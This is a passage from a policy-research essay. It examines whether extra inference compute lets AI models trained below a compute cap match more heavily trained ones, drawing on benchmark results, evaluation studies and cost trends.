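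Someone trying to get around a cap can't use the larger model, so they don't need to match total compute. They only need the smaller model to do the task. For them, the important result is that extra inference barely helped on the hardest problems. Those were the hardest problems for that particular model, so a better model permitted under the cap would have a different, harder set of problems it couldn't solve.

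The set-up favoured the smaller model in some ways. The larger model got no extra inference, and the comparison left out the computation used for the 2,048 attempts. Snell and colleagues had also trained the small model to revise its answers, which a limit on post-training might forbid. On the other hand, the work predates reasoning models, and Snell and colleagues expected better methods to follow.

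*Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025) reports better results on similar problems. With a well-chosen search method, a 1-billion-parameter model beat a 405-billion-parameter one on MATH-500, a set of competition problems. It also reports that a 7-billion-parameter model beat OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1 on MATH-500 and the 2024 AIME. These figures don't give an exact exchange rate between training and inference compute, because parameters are only one part of training compute and the search relied on a second model to score the steps. But they show that a ratio of 14 was far from the limit on problems of this kind.

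In theory, extra inference should replace less training on harder tasks. *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) analyzes a simplified mathematical model in which a system draws several candidate answers and a scorer picks one. In this model, drawing more candidates is better than training on more data when the scorer is good and the task is easy enough, but the advantage shrinks as the task gets harder.

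### What public test results show

Ruiloba Portilla (2026), in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, used public test results to try to estimate how much training compute extra inference can replace. He did the work during a fellowship at MIRI, though it doesn't necessarily reflect the organisation's views. Scores and token counts came from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, and most of the training compute figures came from Epoch AI. The four benchmarks were GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions), the 2025 AIME, Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge in many fields) and a test of reasoning over long documents. For each benchmark, he sorted the results into eight bands by the number of tokens used and averaged the ten best scores in each band.

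Scores rose with the number of tokens, but by less and less, and eventually levelled off. Ruiloba Portilla split the models by half-year of release and found diminishing returns in every period. Newer models scored higher with the same number of tokens. On most of the benchmarks, the number of tokens used to reach the best score also grew over time, so scores now level off at a higher number of tokens. The gain from each additional token showed no consistent trend across periods.

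Models with more training compute also scored higher at any given number of tokens. Ruiloba Portilla infers that training compute still limits what a model can do, and that a training threshold remains useful.

Ruiloba Portilla's evidence for a plateau has two weaknesses. Scores cannot exceed 100%, so curves must flatten on a benchmark that models have nearly mastered, even if extra inference could still help on harder problems. The data also cover only single runs of each benchmark. He acknowledges that they leave out repeated sampling with selection, where Brown and colleagues saw coverage keep rising over thousands of attempts.

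For a closer comparison, he used two open models that OpenAI released on the same day. The larger one, gpt-oss-120b, took about nine times as much training compute as gpt-oss-20b. Users can set how much each model reasons, so he could compare how much each gained from more tokens. The larger model scored higher at every token budget. On SciCode, a benchmark of scientific programming, it gained 5.15 times as much as the smaller one from the same proportional increase in tokens. On tau2-bench, which tests models on customer-service tasks, the smaller model gained more. The larger model generally gained more on harder benchmarks.

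Ruiloba Portilla concludes from this that inference replaces training most effectively on hard, long tasks, but his results suggest the opposite. If the larger model gains more from extra reasoning on hard tasks, then giving both models more tokens widens the gap between them, and the smaller model needs a growing multiple of the larger one's tokens to match it. This fits what Snell and colleagues found. But the evidence is weak because each slope comes from only two settings of one model.

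### Checking the figure of 1.4

Ruiloba Portilla's best-known result is that saving one order of magnitude of training compute requires about 1.4 orders of magnitude more inference. This result is for a score of 70% on GPQA Diamond. To reach that score, models trained with about 10^24 FLOP needed 1.6 million tokens in total over a full run of the benchmark, and models trained with ten times as much compute needed 111,300.

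The two counts differ by a factor of 14.4, or 1.16 orders of magnitude, while the headline figure of 1.4 orders would be a factor of 25. On the numbers given, replacing training therefore takes less extra inference than the headline figure suggests. The corrected ratio is close to Jones's figure of 15, although Jones measured compute and Ruiloba Portilla counted tokens.

Counting tokens overstates the extra compute because a smaller model uses less compute for each token. If both groups of models were compute-optimal, meaning that their developers had split the training budget between parameters and data to minimize prediction error, the number of parameters would grow with the square root of training compute. Models trained with ten times less compute would then have about 3.2 times fewer parameters and use about 3.2 times less compute per token. They would use 14.4 times as many tokens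 but only about 4.5 times as many FLOP, an increase of roughly 0.7 orders of magnitude.

Real models often depart from that assumption. The two gpt-oss models differ ninefold in training compute but only 1.4-fold in active parameters (5.1 billion against 3.6 billion). With that parameter ratio, the gap in inference FLOP would be about tenfold. The data suggest that making up for a tenfold cut in training compute takes between 4.5 and 10 times more inference FLOP, depending on how training compute is divided between model size and data.

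A developer under a cap could also divide training compute between model size and data in a way that suits heavy inference. In *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, Roberts and colleagues used 106 small models to fit formulas that consider model size, training data and number of attempts together. According to the formulas, the best model for fixed training and inference budgets is much smaller than usual and trained on far more than the customary 20 tokens per parameter. A smaller model does worse on each attempt, but the same inference budget allows more attempts. Models that the team trained this way did better than conventional ones, though all had fewer than 1 billion parameters and the tasks were simple. If the result holds at larger sizes, exchange rates between training and inference measured on existing models underestimate what a developer could achieve by designing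 a model for heavy inference.

Another problem with Ruiloba Portilla's data could bias the rate in the opposite direction. He compared models that different companies had built at different times, so training and inference were not the only things that varied. Training methods improved over the period, and newer models also tend to use more tokens. If the smaller models that reached 70% were recent reasoning models and the larger ones were older, better training methods account for part of what looks like the effect of extra tokens, and a small model of the same age as the large ones would have needed more tokens.

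There are also few models in each combination of training compute, token count and release date. Each average covers only the ten best results in its group, which in a sparse group may be all of them, including the poor ones. For most closed models, the training compute is an estimate. Ruiloba Portilla calls the lack of data the main limitation of his analysis and says it prevents him from telling whether the exchange rate is changing. A factor of about ten is a reasonable reading of his results, but they don't support a more precise figure.

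### The example of a 10^24 FLOP model

Ord offers a rule of thumb for converting inference into training:

effective orders of magnitude = orders of training + 0.7 × orders of extra inference

The 0.7 lies within the range of 0.5 to 1 that he takes from Jones and from Villalobos and Atkinson. The 1.4 in Ruiloba Portilla's analysis implies almost the same number, since 1 / 1.4 is 0.71. The corrected figure implies 0.86. Token counts are the right measure here because making one model write ten times as many tokens takes about ten times as many FLOP.

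For Ord's example of a 10^24 FLOP model with 10,000 times the usual inference compute, the rule gives an exponent of 24 + 0.7 × 4 = 26.8, or about 6 × 10^26 FLOP, which he rounds to 10^27. This result holds only if the model can use all the extra inference. If the gains stop after three orders of magnitude, the result is about 10^26, and if they stop after two, it is about 3 × 10^25. The table shows the equivalent training compute under different assumptions.

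| Training replaced by each order of inference | Gains stop after 100 times | Gains stop after 1,000 times | Gains continue to 10,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 orders | 10^25 | 3 × 10^25 | 10^26 |
| 0.7 orders | 3 × 10^25 | 10^26 | 6 × 10^26 |
| 1 order | 10^26 | 10^27 | 10^28 |

The results span a factor of 1,000. On most tasks, the columns with a plateau seem more realistic. In a later version of his paper, *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (2025), Ord himself writes that gains often level off after a few orders of magnitude. On problems with a good answer checker, Villalobos and Atkinson estimate that extra inference can keep replacing training over a much wider range, but each order of magnitude of inference then replaces only about half to two-thirds of an order of magnitude of training.

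Ruiloba Portilla thinks his findings slightly weaken Ord's example, but his exchange rate does not. At 1.4 orders of magnitude of inference for each order of training, 10,000 times more inference is equivalent to 2.9 orders of magnitude more training compute, which again comes to nearly 10^27 FLOP. Only the plateau could weaken the example, and even in the lowest cell of the table, the model performs like one with ten times as much training compute as the cap allows.

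A model given extra inference performs like one with more training only on tasks where inference can substitute for training. With extra inference, a model trained on 10^24 FLOP may match a larger model's score on contest mathematics but still lack its factual knowledge or fail at the hardest tasks the larger model can do.

Ord's later paper also draws a milder conclusion about policy. It says that inference scaling complicates compute thresholds, whereas the earlier version described it as "breaking" the strategy of using them. He points out that larger models benefit from extra inference too, so the most capable systems are still likely to be those with the most training. That is a good defence of a reporting threshold, which only has to identify the leading systems. It doesn't defend a cap, because under a cap there are no larger models and the danger comes from what the permitted ones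 can do.

### Paying for every answer

A developer pays for training once but pays for inference with every answer, so capability that comes from inference is expensive to use widely. Ord explains that extra inference reduces the number of copies of a model a company can run. After training a frontier model, a company can use the same chips to run it, and Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, has estimated that they could run millions of copies. If every task needs 100 times more inference, those chips can handle only 1% as many tasks.

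An October 2026 report in Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* estimates that AI chips shipped through 2027 could have enough memory to run between 33 million and 171 million agents (systems that carry out tasks over many steps) based on frontier models at the same time. If each task needed 1,000 agents working in parallel, those chips could handle roughly 33,000 to 171,000 tasks at once. That would be enough for a very large research programme, though not enough to replace a national workforce.

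Supporters of a cap can take some comfort, because even if extra inference raises a permitted model to a level of capability the cap was meant to prevent, only a few people could use it at that level, and only for a few tasks. Ord expects that the first systems to reach human level this way might cost more than human workers. Researchers could then study these systems, and officials could see them demonstrated, before the systems had much effect on society.

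A weapons programme or an AI laboratory may need only a few successes. At an illustrative price of $5 per million tokens, an ordinary answer of 1,000 tokens costs half a cent, and one that uses 10,000 times as many tokens costs $50. For a longer task that normally takes a million tokens, the same multiple raises the cost from $5 to $50,000, which a government or a large company could still afford for an important problem.

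Once expensive inference has found a security hole or a better training method, the result can also be reused without repeating the search. Villalobos and Atkinson suggest that AI companies might use models amplified by extra inference to speed up their own research, even though they couldn't offer them to the public. Ord adds in his later paper that inference scaling may increase some risks from stolen models. A business run on a stolen model would still face the full cost of inference, but someone who wants help with a biological weapon may need only a few good answers, and extra inference increases the number of models that could provide them.

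When only a few tasks need doing, extra inference takes less computation than a larger training run, even where such runs are legal. If an answer with 10,000 times the normal computation takes 10^18 FLOP, as in the earlier example, training a model with 10^27 FLOP to avoid the extra inference would reduce total computation only after about a billion such answers.

### How long the cost will last

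Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) summarizes and disputes Ord's case that inference will stay expensive. Ord argues that reinforcement learning improves reasoning models mainly by teaching them to make good use of longer outputs. To benefit from more of this training, users therefore have to buy more inference each time they use the model.

He also argues that reinforcement learning uses compute less efficiently than inference. His evidence is a pair of charts that OpenAI published with o1. With 100 times more inference, the model's score on the AIME rose from about 20% to 80%. With 100 times more reinforcement learning, it rose from about 33% to 66%, a gain roughly half as large. At that rate, matching the gain from inference would take 10,000 times more reinforcement learning. He found a broadly similar pattern in OpenAI's later models.

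Epoch AI agrees that new abilities are expensive at first, and that when a model can already solve a task with enough inference, more inference often seems more efficient than more reinforcement learning. It doubts the figure of 10,000 because OpenAI had removed the numbers from the compute axes and the charts have few points. Better algorithms can also change the slope. In one published comparison at a much smaller scale, a newer reinforcement learning method gained more than twice as much from extra compute as an older one.

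Epoch AI estimates that the cost of reaching a given level of capability falls by a factor of very roughly 5 to 10 each year. This happens because developers train smaller models to imitate larger ones, make models reason more concisely and improve the software that runs them, while chips get cheaper for the same amount of computation. At the faster rate, a task that costs $50,000 when a model first manages it would cost $500 two years later. A capability that needs 10,000 times the usual spending today would need only the usual spending in four years at the faster rate, or about six at the slower one.

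Epoch AI's example comes from FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult mathematics problems. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to solve roughly 27% of them. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million. The number of tokens fell by a factor of nearly nine, but GPT-5.2's tokens cost more each, so the total cost fell only about threefold. At that rate, the cost would fall about fivefold in a year.

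By some estimates, prices per token have fallen faster than this. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that the price per token for the same performance fell more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025, with large differences between tasks. Ruiloba Portilla cites an Epoch AI estimate that prices fall by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, with a median of 50. These figures don't account for how many tokens a model uses, so a user who switches to a model with cheaper tokens saves little if that model needs ten times as many to finish the same task. Epoch AI gives this as a reason not to rely on its own earlier estimate, and adds that developers may have tuned their models to the benchmarks used for that estimate.

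Ruiloba Portilla therefore calculated the cost of running a whole set of benchmarks, the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, by multiplying the token price by the number of tokens. Across several levels of capability, the cost fell by a median factor of 73 a year, compared with an earlier estimate of 82 for the price per token alone. But his result depends heavily on the method. The factor rose to 32,000 when he gave more weight to the more precise estimates, and dropped to 27 when he removed one level of capability that the expensive o1 had distorted. The evidence suggests that the price of a finished task falls more slowly than the price of a token, but nobody has a reliable figure for the difference.

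Some of the rise in spending per task also comes from models taking on larger tasks, rather than thinking longer about the same problem. A model that does a week's work will cost more to run than one that does an hour's, even if both are equally efficient. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* makes this distinction and argues that most recent progress probably doesn't come from unsustainable increases in inference. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) supports both sides of the dispute. It finds that the price of a given benchmark score has fallen remarkably fast, but also that much of the progress in top scores required more expensive models.

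Ord and Epoch AI are partly discussing different things. The best performance available at any moment can remain expensive while last year's best becomes cheap. Someone trying to get around a cap may therefore save a great deal of money by waiting. A compute shortage could interrupt this fall in prices, however. In *Is a compute crunch coming*, Epoch AI warns that a shortage is likely if demand keeps growing as it has, and that it would raise the price of frontier capabilities while everyday users moved to smaller models.

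A cap would affect these prices. Much of the past decline came from small models that learned from larger and newer ones, and a cap would stop developers from building larger teachers. MIRI's draft would also restrict research on better algorithms. Cheaper chips and better software for running models could still bring prices down, but probably more slowly than in the years Epoch AI used for its estimate.

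## Whether models below a cap have reached what it was meant to forbid

No country has capped AI training, so nobody has seen a cap succeed or fail. The closest available test is to pick a threshold of training compute and look at what models below it have done since. Step three of the argument is that extra inference can lift a permitted model to the forbidden level. That claim would pass this test if a model below the threshold, given more inference compute, did something that only models above the threshold could do when it was set.

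Such a result can be credited to inference only if the same model, with unchanged parameters, fails with an ordinary inference budget and succeeds with a larger one. Otherwise the cause may be better training methods, which also weaken a cap, but in a different way that MIRI's draft tries to prevent by restricting research. The system also has to pick its final answer without knowing the solution.

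### GPT-4's results and the European line

The EU allows models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP but presumes that they pose systemic risk, which brings safety duties for their providers. Although this threshold is not a cap, it can stand in for one. When negotiators settled on it in late 2023, the best-known model above it was GPT-4, which Epoch AI puts at about 2 × 10^25 FLOP. MIRI puts two later open models below it, DeepSeek-R1 at about 4 × 10^24 and gpt-oss-120b at about 5 × 10^24. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that training the larger model took 2.1 million hours on H100 chips. Even if every chip had worked at its full 16-bit speed the whole time, the total would be about 7.5 × 10^24 FLOP, still under the threshold.

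*The Inference Gap* uses DeepSeek-R1 as its example of a model that escapes a threshold, because R1 matched the reported performance of OpenAI's o1. The comparison doesn't establish this. OpenAI has not published o1's training compute, so o1 may not be above the threshold. o1 also reasons at length before it answers, so the match doesn't show that inference made up for a difference in training.

The gpt-oss models allow a better comparison because users can set their reasoning effort to low, medium or high without changing the parameters. The table shows their scores without tools, except on SWE-bench Verified, which tests models on real software problems. The GPT-4 figures date from 2023. OpenAI published those for MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) and Codeforces (a site that rates competitive programmers), and the GPQA figure comes from the paper that introduced that benchmark.

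| Test | GPT-4 | gpt-oss-20b, low | gpt-oss-20b, high | gpt-oss-120b, low | gpt-oss-120b, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 86.4% | 80.4% | 85.3% | 85.9% | 90.0% |
| GPQA Diamond | about 39% | 56.8% | 71.5% | 67.1% | 80.1% |
| Codeforces rating | 392 | 1366 | 2230 | 1595 | 2463 |
| 2025 AIME | – | 37.1% | 91.7% | 50.4% | 92.5% |
| SWE-bench Verified | – | 37.4% | 60.7% | 47.9% | 62.4% |
| HealthBench | – | 40.4% | 42.5% | 53.0% | 57.6% |

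On GPQA, gpt-oss-120b scored 28 points higher than GPT-4 at low effort, and high effort added another 13. More than half of the gain on Codeforces also appeared at low effort. Low effort still involves some written reasoning, so training doesn't account for all of the 28 points, but better data and training methods probably explain more of the gap than the effort setting does. A cap of 10^25 FLOP meant to hold AI at GPT-4's level in science questions and programming would have failed within two years, even if every user had left the setting on low.

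The comparison is rough because testers prompted the models differently and the training data for gpt-oss may have included some GPQA questions, which were public before the data ends in June 2024. These problems could explain a few points of the gap, but hardly all 28. On MMLU, which is mostly a test of knowledge, at low effort the larger gpt-oss model only matched GPT-4.

### Two models on either side of MIRI's line

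The same table also allows a test of a lower cap. According to OpenAI, gpt-oss-20b took almost ten times fewer chip-hours to train than gpt-oss-120b. That puts the smaller model at roughly 5 × 10^23 FLOP, below MIRI's limit of 10^24, while the larger one is above it. OpenAI used the same kind of post-training for both, which removes most of the differences that confound comparisons between companies.

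At high effort, the smaller model beat the larger one at low effort on GPQA, Codeforces, SWE-bench Verified and the AIME, where it won by 41 points. On these tests, longer reasoning more than made up for a ninefold cut in training compute. On MMLU, the smaller model fell just short of the larger one. On HealthBench, which uses doctors' criteria to score answers to realistic medical questions, the smaller model gained only two points from high effort and stayed more than ten points behind. On the hardest HealthBench questions, it did worse at high effort than at medium.

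This is close to the test that step three needs, and the results support step three in mathematics, science and programming. But the owner of the larger model can turn up its effort too, and it then leads again in every row of the table, by under two points on the AIME and SWE-bench Verified and by almost nine on GPQA. OpenAI attributes the smaller model's weakness on GPQA to its size, since that test depends more on knowledge.

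The smaller model may also depend on larger ones. OpenAI trained both models to reason, using methods similar to those it used for o3. If it also used the outputs of larger models as training data, then some of gpt-oss-20b's abilities came from training runs that a cap would have forbidden.

### Thousands of attempts at contest problems

High effort is only the top of a built-in setting, and a determined user can go much further. Samadi, Ficek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models*, did so with problems from the 2025 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a programming contest for school students. The contest has six problems, which divide into 39 subtasks, and contestants may submit up to 50 programs for each problem. The team at Nvidia followed these steps for every subtask:

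1. The model writes up to 5,000 programs.
2. It also writes generators for test inputs, and other programs that check whether the inputs follow the rules of the task.
3. All the candidate programs run on 100 such inputs, and those with identical outputs form a group.
4. One program from each group competes in about ten pairwise contests, in which the model judges which of the two is better.
5. The team submits programs from the groups with the most wins, and stops once a subtask has earned full marks.

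gpt-oss-120b scored 332 points out of 600 with 50 programs per subtask, and 447, enough for a gold medal, with 5,000. Its parameters were the same both times, so the larger budget made the difference. OpenAI had earlier reported gold-level results on the 2024 contest with o3, one of its closed models.

The gains depended on selecting the right programs to submit. When the team picked submissions at random from the 5,000 programs, the score was 300, less than the full method achieved with 50 programs. A majority vote reached only 314. The official grader also helped, since the team used its results to decide when to move on to another subtask, and few tasks outside a contest allow 50 checks by a grader that is always right. The score would have been higher with unlimited submissions, and this gap grew with the number of programs, so selection was becoming the bottleneck.

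All this took little computation. Writing the programs used about 7.3 billion tokens, and the pairwise contests used about the same number. The model has 5.1 billion active parameters, so at the usual estimate of 2 FLOP per active parameter per token, the total was about 1.5 × 10^20 FLOP, or 1/33,000 of the model's training compute.

The same experiment also counts against step three. Samadi and colleagues sampled 5,000 programs per subtask from gpt-oss-20b, from an updated DeepSeek-R1 and from Qwen3-235B, a large model from Alibaba. None of the three would have reached gold even with unlimited submissions. With 100 times the experiment's initial budget, gpt-oss-20b, which is below MIRI's line, failed, while gpt-oss-120b, which is above it, succeeded. Training compute doesn't explain DeepSeek-R1's failure, because MIRI's figures for R1 and gpt-oss-120b are almost the same. How well a model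 uses thousands of attempts depends heavily on how its developer trained it, which a cap in FLOP doesn't measure.

Small models have partly caught up with leading systems at writing mathematical proofs. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) describes an Nvidia model with 3 billion active parameters. The model is probably below MIRI's threshold of 10^24 FLOP, since reaching it would have taken about 56 trillion tokens of pre-training, nearly four times as many as DeepSeek-V3 used. It writes proofs, criticises them and revises them over several rounds. On the harder half of IMO-ProofBench, a set of problems in the style of the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), its score rose from 40.7 in the first round to 53.4 in the fifth. The version of Google's Gemini Deep Think that won gold at the 2025 IMO scored 65.7. Five rounds therefore closed about half the gap between a small open model and one of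 the best systems that existed when MIRI published its draft. The comparison is approximate because another model graded the Nvidia model's proofs, while experts graded Google's.

*QED-Nano* (2026) reports that, after special training, a model with only 4 billion parameters can compete with much larger systems on such proofs. It argues that small models are the practical choice for heavy inference because each attempt takes less compute. A narrow specialist could therefore matter more for a cap than a general model trained with the same amount of compute.

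Larger open models have gone further. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) reports 35 points out of 42 on the 2025 IMO, starting from 128 proof attempts per problem. In *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold*, Moshkov, Ge and colleagues (2026) used that model and two versions they had trained for proofs, and scored 30 on the 2026 problems, just reaching the gold threshold. The system had no proof checker, tools or internet access. The models judged the proofs themselves, so a lack of outside checking is less of an obstacle than it was for the simple voting methods of 2024.

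### Frontier models with larger budgets

The best records of performance at different inference budgets come from models far above any proposed cap. They show how much a larger budget can add and where the gains stop, but not that a capped model would reach the level the cap was meant to forbid.

An early example is o3 on ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles in which the solver must work out a rule from a few examples. In December 2024, the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reported that a preview of o3 scored 75.7% at the smaller of two compute budgets and 87.5% with 172 times as much compute. That is a gain of about 5 percentage points for each tenfold increase in compute. Two budgets are too few to tell where the scores would have levelled off.

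*Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (Land, 2026) describes a search system for ARC-AGI-2, the harder successor to ARC-AGI-1. The system collected up to 29 answers per puzzle from GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5. Some prompts gave the puzzle as text, some gave it as a picture, and some asked for a program. Three copies of GPT-5.2 then read all the reasoning side by side and chose two answers to submit, as the rules allow. The system solved 72.9% of the puzzles at $38.99 each. The best single model, GPT-5.2 at its highest effort, solved 52.9% at $1.90 each, and Opus 4.5 alone solved 37.6% at $2.40. The system therefore solved 20 percentage points more than GPT-5.2 alone, at about 20 times the cost.

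Land reports a lead of 18.7 points over the best "standalone" models, but one of the two entries he compares with, listed as Gemini 3 Pro at 54.0%, was a refinement system that the company Poetiq had built around Gemini. More answers of the same kind might not fix some of his system's failures. On one puzzle, all 29 answers were wrong. On the hardest puzzles, the models tended to produce the same wrong rule, so he had judges read the reasoning instead of counting votes. He expected the advantage to shrink as single models improved, and when he wrote, newer models had already narrowed it at a fraction of the cost.

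The most demanding test so far uses unsolved mathematics. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, gave five models one attempt at each of 68 conjectures, most of them posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Bloom, who catalogues Erdős's problems, chose ones he considered important and difficult. The models had to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, with limits of $300 and 72 hours per attempt. A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none.

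A mistake in the set-up gave Astra a larger budget than intended. Its prices were not yet public, so the software used those of an older model, which were about half as high. The failed attempts actually cost between $545 and $572. With the extra money, Astra produced one more solution, at $405, which Adamczewski and Bloom left out of the official score.

They then tried Astra again with larger budgets and different set-ups. Across all attempts it solved five of the 68 problems at a total cost of more than $220,000, or about $44,000 per solved problem, compared with roughly $10,000 in the official run. Two problems accounted for most of the successes, one solved in all six attempts and the other in all four. Two more were solved in one attempt out of three. On 56 of the 63 unsolved problems, Astra failed in all 172 completed attempts.

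Those failures don't prove that the models couldn't solve the problems. There were only about three attempts per problem, and a model that succeeds 10% of the time fails three times in a row 73% of the time. By 29 October 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) listed 17 of the 68 as solved by someone, many of them in OpenAI's release of over 700 proofs. The models also had to use some of their budget to write proofs in Lean rather than to find them. An AI-generated solution to another Erdős problem took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical prose and 1.2 million lines in Lean, according to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026).

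The extra attempts included both longer runs and repeated ones, so they don't show which helped more. *h1* (2026) has some evidence from formal proofs. It ran frontier models in a simple loop, where they kept revising their proofs and changing approach, and found that extending one attempt can be more efficient than starting again, even on open problems. One successful attempt took 95 hours. On FrontierMath, an older benchmark, repetition alone had nearly stopped helping. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* estimated that after 32 runs of GPT-5, another 100 would add few new solutions. Newer models have since passed 70%.

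### Why one budget is not enough for a safety test

A model's test score depends partly on when the tester stops it. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*. They work mainly at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models. They ran six Anthropic and OpenAI models, released between May 2025 and March 2026, with much larger token budgets than usual. When a model filled its context window, it summarised its earlier work and continued. It could also submit new answers repeatedly, up to a generous limit.

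| Benchmark | Usual budget in tokens | Budget tested | Average gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro (software) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| TerminalBench (computer tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| HealthBench, hard questions | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

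The gains on the two software benchmarks were small partly because the budgets were already large. HealthBench's usual budget is tiny, but raising it more than 600-fold still produced almost no gain. The gpt-oss models showed similar results on medical questions. The FrontierMath figure is uncertain because it is based on 12 problems and the gain varied widely between models.

These scores are also generous, because a task counted as solved if any submission was right. In half of the runs, the software told the model whether each submission was correct. On Humanity's Last Exam, the gain was 15.5 points with this feedback and 8.3 without it. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or last submission in the runs without feedback, success rates fell on most benchmarks. On HealthBench, models often reached a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one.

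AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that all ten models tested on 71 short cybersecurity tasks were still improving at 50 million tokens. The software told the models whether they had succeeded. The models solved about 8% of the tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget added about the same number of percentage points to the success rate. A run at 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average, which a private person could easily afford.

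The token budget also affects the length of the tasks a model appears able to complete. AISI's *More compute, more capability* estimates how long a cyber task can be, measured by the hours a skilled person would need, for a model to still succeed at it 80% of the time. For the best recent models, this was about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million. The number of tokens a task needs grows roughly in line with the time it takes a person, so a fixed budget cuts off the longest tasks first, and these may matter most for safety. In one simulated network that would take an expert about 20 hours, no model finished with fewer than 30 million tokens.

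Newer models gained more from a larger inference budget than older ones. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models in the study levelled off early, while most later ones kept improving. Whether this helps or hurts a cap depends on the cause, which can't be determined from the study. If the ability to use tens of millions of tokens comes mainly from more training compute, models below a cap will level off early and the cap will be more effective than Ord's example suggests. If it comes mainly from better post-training, a developer can give it to a small model too. The contrast between DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b at the IOI suggests post-training is the cause, but this compares only two models.

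A test at one budget therefore gives only a lower bound on what the model can do with more. The gpt-oss release is an example. OpenAI fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b to be as dangerous as possible in biology and cybersecurity, and concluded in August 2025 that it didn't reach the "High" risk level in either. Within about two months, Samadi and colleagues had used their own method to raise the same model from 332 points to a gold medal. Their result doesn't contradict OpenAI's conclusion, which concerned other abilities, but it shows how soon after a release someone can find a much better way to use inference-time computation, when nobody can recall the copies people have already downloaded.

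*The Inference Gap* calls this problem "evaluation staleness" and recommends testing models at the largest budget they will have in use. A company that runs its own model can set such a maximum, but an open model has none. AISI now tests at several budgets and checks whether larger ones still let the model reach harder tasks before it treats a score as the model's limit. It is also looking for ways to predict results at large budgets from runs at smaller ones, because with steady gains per doubling of the budget, each further improvement takes more computation than the last.

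The designers of a cap also depend on these tests. They can find out whether 10^24 FLOP is low enough only by testing existing models trained with about that much compute. If the testers use ordinary inference budgets, they will underestimate what those models can do, and the designers may set the cap too high.

### The experiment that is missing

Step three holds for a modest gap in training and for tasks with clear answers. On contest mathematics, science questions and programming, a model trained with less than 10^24 FLOP has beaten a model trained with nine times as much compute when the smaller one reasoned at length and the larger one reasoned briefly. With thousands of attempts and careful selection, a model below 10^25 FLOP has won gold in a programming contest where it would otherwise have fallen short of gold. On medical questions and broad knowledge, extra inference has closed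 much less of the gap. None of these results shows a permitted model doing weeks of independent research or running a long cyber operation, which are closer to what supporters of a cap fear. The results are even further from showing that any amount of inference would turn such a model into a superintelligence.

A better experiment would test models that one developer has trained by the same methods, some below the proposed cap and some above it, with the training compute published for each. Testers would run every model with amounts of inference compute from the usual level up to 10,000 times as much, counting the tokens used to choose an answer as well as those used to produce it. They would include long tasks and tasks without an answer checker, and report where each model's performance levels off. If the smaller models levelled off below the larger models' performance at the usual level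 of inference compute, the cap would be effective for those tasks.

Running gpt-oss-20b five times on each of AISI's 71 cyber tasks, with up to 50 million tokens per run, would take little compute. The total would be at most 18 billion tokens, or about 1.3 × 10^20 FLOP by the usual rule. That is about 1/4,000 of the model's training compute, though the rule leaves out some of the work in such long runs. Finding suitable models would be harder. The two gpt-oss models give only one point on each side of MIRI's line, and plotting a curve would require several more models from a developer willing to publish how it trained them.

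## When inference becomes training

In the experiments described so far, extra inference improved a model's answers without changing its parameters. A developer can also save the best answers and train a model on them. The developer then runs the long reasoning once, and later users get some of the benefit without repeating it. As a result, the high cost of heavy inference does less to protect a cap on training. It also becomes unclear whether the computation that produced the saved answers was inference or training.

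### One computation, two names

Reinforcement learning already mixes inference and training, because the model has to write the attempts it learns from, called *rollouts*. While the model writes a rollout, the chips do the same arithmetic as when it answers a customer.

By the usual rules of thumb, generating a token takes 2 FLOP per active parameter and training on it takes 6. If a developer trains on every attempt the model generates, inference accounts for a quarter of the compute. But developers often discard attempts the model can't learn from, such as those on a problem where every attempt succeeded. A developer who trains on one attempt in ten uses 20 FLOP per parameter on generation for every 6 on training, so inference makes up 77% of the training run's compute.

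The developer can also separate the steps. On Monday the model might write a million solutions, and a checker would keep the ones that work. On Tuesday the developer would train the model on those solutions, which are *synthetic data*, meaning training data that a model has written. The effect resembles one large step of reinforcement learning, but it would appear in the records as an inference job followed by a small training run.

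Ord thinks developers may want such data because they are short of good text. The indexed web has about 30 times as many tokens as a GPT-4-level training run uses, but much of it is poor. With extra inference, a model can write proofs and programs until some pass a check, or draft essays, edit them over several rounds and keep the best. It can also rate documents that people wrote so that the developer can drop the worst, which uses a lot of inference but produces no synthetic data.

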